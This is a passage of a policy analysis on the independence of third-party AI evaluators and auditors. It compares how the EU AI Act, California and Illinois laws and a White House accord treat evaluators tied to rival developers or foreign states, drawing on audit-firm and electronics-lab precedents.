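The PCAOB kept inspecting Chinese audit firms in 2023 and 2024, and fined some of them. It is less clear how complete its access has been since then. If China obstructs the inspectors again, the PCAOB can reverse its 2022 decision that it had access, which would start the two-year period before a trading ban.

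In February 2023, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged state-owned companies to stop using the four largest international accounting firms when their contracts ended, partly to protect data. Bloomberg cited unnamed sources, and the government hadn't published an order. Many state companies dropped PwC in 2024, but this is weak evidence of concern about data, because Chinese regulators were then punishing PwC for its audits of the failed property developer Evergrande.

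An ownership test like the FCC's would have missed the tie that reportedly worried Chinese officials. The mainland members of these four networks are Chinese partnerships with mostly Chinese staff. They share a brand, methods and some systems with firms in New York and London, but those firms don't own them.

### What each remedy would require for AI

The three arrangements concern electronics and accounts, so applying them to AI models is an inference and not something the official documents propose.

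| Remedy | Protection against leaks | Protection against bias | Main requirement for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude by ownership | Strong against known owners | Removes one motive but doesn't check the tests | A list of barred owners and enough other evaluators |
| Supervise locally | Keeps secrets from competitors better than from the host state | Strong if the host chooses the tests and publishes the results | A copy of the model in the host country |
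| Inspect by treaty | Limits what foreign inspectors see and copy | Strong if they can choose any evaluation and see all the records | Mutual access and a penalty for refusing it |

**Exclusion by ownership** would be the simplest to write into a rule. Under the FCC's threshold, Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI would have disqualified Scale from testing Meta's competitors if Meta had been on the list of barred owners, even though the shares carried no votes. Anthropic's reported stake of under 2% in Goodfire would fall below even the 5% reporting level. A rule for AI would also need a separate test for donors to nonprofit evaluators.

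The FCC can exclude a laboratory because manufacturers need a test report from a laboratory it recognizes. AI evaluators generally don't need such recognition, and a ban would not stop CAISI or Shanghai AI Laboratory from downloading and testing a rival country's open-weight model. The FCC also had hundreds of other laboratories to fall back on, and still allowed more than two years for the change. There are so few AI evaluators that a ban based on location could leave some countries without a qualified one.

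**Local supervision** would suit a developer that wants to sell a closed model in a country that distrusts it. A Chinese developer, for instance, could pay for a centre in Britain with government-vetted British staff, while a public body chose the tests and published the results. The centre would need the model's weights, a version without safeguards, and records of how the developer trained it. It would also need an equivalent of the binary check to confirm that customers were using the model it had tested. Comparing digital fingerprints of the weights would confirm this for a copy running in Britain, but not for one running on the developer's servers in China.

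Stolen model weights would hurt a developer more than stolen source code was likely to hurt Huawei. A competitor with the code would still have to manufacture and sell the equipment, whereas one with the weights could run the model within hours. American developers are therefore unlikely to accept such a centre in Beijing. A centre the size of Huawei's would also struggle to keep up, because developers can update a model every few weeks and Huawei's produced 30 reports in a year.

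**Inspection by treaty** could work without either state giving its rival a model. When the PCAOB inspects the audit of a Chinese company, it checks the auditor's work rather than repeating the audit. Chinese and American evaluators could likewise test their own country's models, while inspectors from the other country examined the test records and interviewed the evaluators. The inspectors would have to choose which evaluations to review, because a government would offer its best ones. They would also need to see full transcripts, but these can reveal a model's abilities and weaknesses, so inspectors would have to read some of them without making copies.

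This remedy depends most on what a country loses by refusing it. The threat of a trading ban changed the Chinese government's position because Chinese companies valued their American listings. No similar threat exists in AI at present. DeepSeek and Moonshot give away many of their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China, so neither country could easily punish the other's developers by closing its market. The two countries would also have to agree on standards for judging each other's tests.

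A treaty on AI could start with something narrower than the audit agreement. The American and Chinese governments might agree on one test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, which threaten both countries. Each side's inspectors could then watch the other's evaluators run the test on models whose weights are already public, so neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model. Both governments would learn whether their evaluators get the same result from the same weights. American and Chinese state testers have not yet publicly tried this together.

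## What laws and public commitments require

Most rules that call for independent AI evaluators require independence only from the developer being tested. Of the measures that the European Union, California, Illinois and the White House had adopted by early December 2026, only the EU's expressly cover an evaluator's ties to other developers. None of the measures names funding from a rival state as a conflict.

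Three hypothetical evaluators, each hoping to test Anthropic's Claude, show how the rules differ. OpenAI owns 10% of the first. The second has a lead evaluator who left OpenAI three months ago and kept no shares. The third gets most of its money from the Chinese government. None has any tie to Anthropic.

### Certifying high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest rule about competitors. Some high-risk AI systems, such as those in certain medical devices, need a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national authority has approved to assess them. Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the developer, which the Act calls the provider, and of "any competitors of the provider". Their managers and assessors may not take part in designing or marketing high-risk systems, and they must keep what they learn confidential. The EU's 2017 law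 on medical devices already had a similar clause about competitors.

Article 31 sets no ownership threshold, so the national authority would have to decide whether OpenAI's 10% stake was too much. It would probably decide that it was, since an evaluator can hardly be independent of a competitor that owns a tenth of it. Article 31 wouldn't cover the lead evaluator's old job, because it concerns what assessors do now and sets no waiting period. Chinese funding wouldn't count as a tie to a competitor unless the money came through a competing developer. A notified body must normally be established under the law of an EU country, but a company in Munich could meet that condition and still depend on Chinese government grants.

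The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Few developers therefore need a certificate yet.

Article 31 also doesn't apply to work like METR's at Anthropic or Goodfire's at OpenAI. It covers notified bodies, which certify systems for particular uses. Claude and ChatGPT run on general-purpose models, which have their own rules and don't need a certificate.

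### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories commit to using "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer searches early and finds nobody suitable.

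The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, is working out what "independent" should mean. It presented a scoring system for evaluators to 19 expert organizations at a workshop on 15 July 2026 and published the workshop report on 21 October. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be "free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence". Anthropic has no influence over any of the three invented evaluators, so all of them could get full marks on that definition.

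The AI Office could still widen its criteria for financial and management independence. Workshop participants suggested clarifications to them, and the AI Office says its views may change. Extending the criteria to cover competitors would be a much smaller step than amending the Act.

### Experts who test models for the Commission

The Commission can also test a general-purpose model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. Under Article 68 of the Act, these experts must be independent of "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models, including the tested developer's competitors. The same condition applies to the scientific panel, which advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models.

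The Commission reserves most of the panel's seats for nationals of EU countries and close partners such as Norway. This rule does little to detect ties to a rival state. A French professor whose laboratory depends on Chinese grants meets the nationality condition, while a Canadian with no ties to any government or company must compete for one of the few other seats.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how officials should judge the independence of the experts they appoint to test models. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Officials must consider shared ownership, management, personnel and resources, as well as contracts with the tested developer "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. Every expert must also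 make a declaration of interest.

The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically disqualifies an evaluator. The evaluator would have to declare OpenAI's 10% stake, and the Commission could reject it for that reason. If the Commission appointed the former OpenAI employee personally, her old employment contract would fall within the 12 months. If it appointed her organization instead, her past job would be easier to overlook, because the organization had no contract with OpenAI. The regulation doesn't list state funding, although an expert might have to declare it.

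The tested developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end an appointment if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence. Anthropic could therefore challenge an evaluator that OpenAI partly owned. It could also use a trivial tie as a pretext for objecting to a strict evaluator, but the Commission decides.

Experts could see a model's weights and source code, because the Commission can demand both, along with all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that record what the testers do. This prevents the developer from studying the tests while they are under way, but it removes a record that could show an expert copying something for a competitor, so the Commission would be wise to keep its own log. Experts must maintain security measures throughout their appointment, and under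 the EU treaties their duty of secrecy continues after it ends.

The regulation mentions later jobs with competitors in only one place. A developer facing a fine may hire outside lawyers and technical experts to read the Commission's unredacted evidence, which could include other companies' secrets. If one of them joins the developer or another company in the same market during the investigation or within three years after it, both the expert and the developer must promptly tell the Commission. The expert must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents. But they may start the job immediately, and the article on experts who test models contains no similar requirements.

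### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the state to open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may check whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law on AI. Voluntary research such as METR's study of Anthropic's progress probably wouldn't count as such an audit.

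An auditor must "maintain independence from the auditee", the company under audit. It must also turn down an audit if any financial, business or employment tie could be expected to compromise its judgement. A court could read this second rule as covering ties to anyone, and then OpenAI's 10% stake would probably bar the evaluator from auditing Anthropic. But the rule comes straight after the duty to be independent of the auditee, so the evaluator could argue that it covers only ties to Anthropic. Large payments from the Chinese government raise the same question.

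The more specific rules cover only ties to the auditee. An auditor may not assign anyone who worked for the auditee in the past 12 months and had significant responsibility there for the matter under audit. The former OpenAI employee could therefore audit Anthropic but not her own past work at OpenAI. People working on an audit may not negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit, which would have ruled out the METR evaluator's talks with Anthropic if that assessment had been a covered audit. Auditors also may not check systems they helped build, which could prevent Goodfire from auditing the OpenAI safeguards it is helping to improve.

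The legislature weakened the bill in some respects before passing it. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it, and from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The signed text has neither rule, so developers must rely on contracts, trade-secret law and professional duties to prevent leaks. The public won't learn much about conflicts from the registry either, because auditors don't have to list their owners or funders when they register. The state agency in charge can adopt further professional standards, so it could address both problems without a new law.

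The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors it considers especially competent as independent verification organizations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, and the agency then has a year to write the criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant is good at "identifying and managing potential conflicts of interest", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). That wording is broad enough to include ties to rivals, but a separate provision requires independence only from "the party being assessed". Each organization must report every year any funding changes that bear on its conflicts of interest.

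SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know which tests are hard to game, and each has a reason to object if a rival proposes a standard that suits the rival's own models. But they may also agree on standards that all their companies can easily meet. The groups must also include AI safety experts, which should make that harder.

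SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a verification organization. An audit can count as evidence if someone sues the developer, but it doesn't settle the case. Newsom has asked a group of experts whether California should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and set standards for an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, but it is unclear whether the group has done so.

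### Compulsory audits in Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's requirements for managing catastrophic risks.

In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same ban in the signed law. The wording sets no minimum, so Anthropic's reported stake of under 2% in Goodfire should stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, but not from auditing its rival OpenAI. Similarly, Meta couldn't hire Scale AI as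 an auditor because it bought 49% of the company, but Google still could, even though it left Scale because of that purchase.

The Senate's version also requires the audit report to list "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved in the audit". The former OpenAI employee would have to be listed if a job that ended three months ago counts as a conflict, a term the text doesn't define. OpenAI's 10% stake in the other evaluator might not be listed, because it is the evaluator's conflict rather than a staff member's. The report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts, but an auditor could do that without naming its shareholders.

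The developer must publish the report but may redact it for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. Those reasons would be hard to use to withhold an auditor's personal conflicts, so readers should at least learn about the conflicts.

Illinois addresses leaks more closely than California does. Auditors may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer can make them read documents on its premises, restrict their notes and copies, and impose confidentiality terms. The developer would decide how strict to be, so it could also use these limits to make a critical audit harder.

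The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verification organizations, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Connecticut has already created a pilot programme that lets the state approve up to five verification organizations.

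### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

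The outside check is to come from "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, and it has no penalties, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. All three invented evaluators could therefore do the work, and arguably so could a competitor. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." Taken literally, that would make an exchange like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 a normal form of oversight.

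The board committee could matter more than the vague wording suggests, because it receives the outside auditor's reports directly, which makes it harder for executives to suppress one. But the accord doesn't let the committee choose the auditor, whereas the equivalent committee in financial auditing does choose its own.

Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials distrusted many evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Someone with that view might be too harsh on every developer, but this wouldn't give any one of them an advantage over its rivals. The conflict rules in the accord and the state laws don't mention beliefs, and it is hard to see how they could do so fairly.

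Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said he would name someone to oversee it, and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the whole effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. The obvious place to start would be a legal definition of "independent".

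### How the three evaluators fare

The table applies each rule to an evaluation of Anthropic. Several entries are judgements about general wording that no court or regulator has yet had to interpret.

| Rule | OpenAI owns 10% of the evaluator | The lead left OpenAI three months ago | The Chinese government funds the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 31 (high-risk systems only) | Probably barred | Not covered | Not covered, unless the money comes through a competitor |
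| Code of Practice, as the AI Office explains it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU scientific panel and experts testing for the Commission | Must disclose, and the Commission can refuse | Must disclose, and the Commission can refuse | Not named, but may have to disclose |
| California AB 1405 | Possibly barred | Probably not covered | Possibly barred |
| California SB 813 | No fixed bar, but must manage the conflict | No fixed bar, but must manage the conflict | No fixed bar, but must report relevant funding changes |
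| Illinois SB 315 | Not covered | Must disclose if the old job counts as a conflict | Not covered |
| White House accord | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The gap on ties to rivals exists partly because of who chooses the evaluator. Under the American laws, the developer chooses, so it can protect itself without help from the law. Anthropic, for example, is unlikely to hire an evaluator that it knows OpenAI partly owns. When the Commission appoints the expert, the developer has no such choice, so a rule that covers "any provider" matters more.

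A developer's consent to an evaluator's conflict of interest doesn't protect the public. Anthropic might accept an evaluator with ties to OpenAI because both companies expected it to be lenient. Anthropic also might not know about the tie, because California's registry and Illinois's audit reports don't have to show who owns an auditor. AEF-1 is voluntary, but it would require the evaluator to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it.

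The widest gap in the AI rules concerns state funding. The American rule on electronics laboratories excludes any laboratory in which certain named foreign governments hold at least 10%, but none of the AI rules has an equivalent. One reason may be that American developers choose their own auditors and have little reason to choose one funded by the Chinese government. State funding might be a harder problem for a European regulator, because many of the experts it could appoint to test a Chinese model depend on European or American public money.

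### Strict bans and the supply of evaluators

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, argued for a stricter European rule before the Commission adopted its regulation. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) compared the draft with the rules of two EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years, and also counts unpaid advisory roles. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare five years of interests, including investments and research funding. Both agencies publish the declarations.

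Uuk wanted the Commission to exclude anyone with a current tie to any developer of general-purpose models. Such ties would include research grants, computing access, advisory board seats and the interests of close relatives. He also proposed that experts wait 12 months after an evaluation before joining any such developer, so that the hope of a job wouldn't make them lenient.

A fixed ban on experts with ties to rival developers would also remove one ground for contesting the Commission's findings. A finding by its experts can lead to a fine, and a developer that wants to avoid the fine will look for reasons to discredit them. If officials have merely weighed an expert's tie to a rival and decided it was acceptable, the developer can challenge that decision in court.

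The argument against strict bans is that they would leave too few qualified evaluators. Uuk accepted that the pool of qualified candidates was "very limited" and that experience at a developer can make someone a better evaluator. He therefore proposed letting people move straight from a developer into evaluation until 2 August 2028. After that date, a conflict involving any developer in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. Officials would consider ties that ended between one and three years earlier only if they were to the developer being tested. The former OpenAI employee could test Claude now but would have to wait nine more months under the later rule.

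Banning evaluators with recent ties to any developer excludes many more people than banning only those with recent ties to the developer being tested. Suppose there are 40 qualified people, and 20 of them left a developer in the past year, four from each of five companies. A 12-month ban that covers only the tested developer leaves 36 people eligible for each evaluation, while a ban that covers all five companies leaves 20. If each evaluation needs six people, the narrow ban allows all five companies to be evaluated at the same time, which takes 30 people, while the broad ban allows only three evaluations at once.

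A strict definition of a suitable evaluator could reduce outside testing under the EU's Code of Practice, because the Code excuses developers that can't find one. Each added condition makes that excuse easier to use. The AI Office could limit this by keeping its own list of evaluators that meet the conditions, so that developers couldn't just say they had found nobody.

The shortage is less serious for some kinds of work. Illinois's audits check a developer's compliance with written requirements, and an accounting firm that hires a few AI specialists could probably do much of this. California also lets licensed accountants follow their profession's standards instead of the state's independence rules. Accounting firms would ease the shortage but do little about bias from ties to rivals, which their profession's rules barely cover.

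Changing who pays evaluators can create new ties. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money for evaluators, so that developers can't shop for a good result as bond sellers did before the 2008 financial crisis. But if five developers paid equal shares into such a pool, rivals of the company under test would provide 80% of the industry's money for each evaluation. A ban on funding from any competitor would rule out this arrangement, even though pooling is probably safer than direct payment because no single company could cut off an evaluator it disliked. A sensible ban would exempt pooled money that no contributor controls.

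The Commission's final regulation added the declaration of interest that the draft had lacked, but not the automatic exclusions or the 12-month wait. Omitting them is defensible for past jobs, because experts can't undo them and many of the best candidates have had them, but harder to defend for current ties. OpenAI can sell a 10% stake in an evaluator, and an evaluator can give up a contract, so a ban on ties to rivals during the evaluation would exclude far fewer people than a ban that also covered the previous year.
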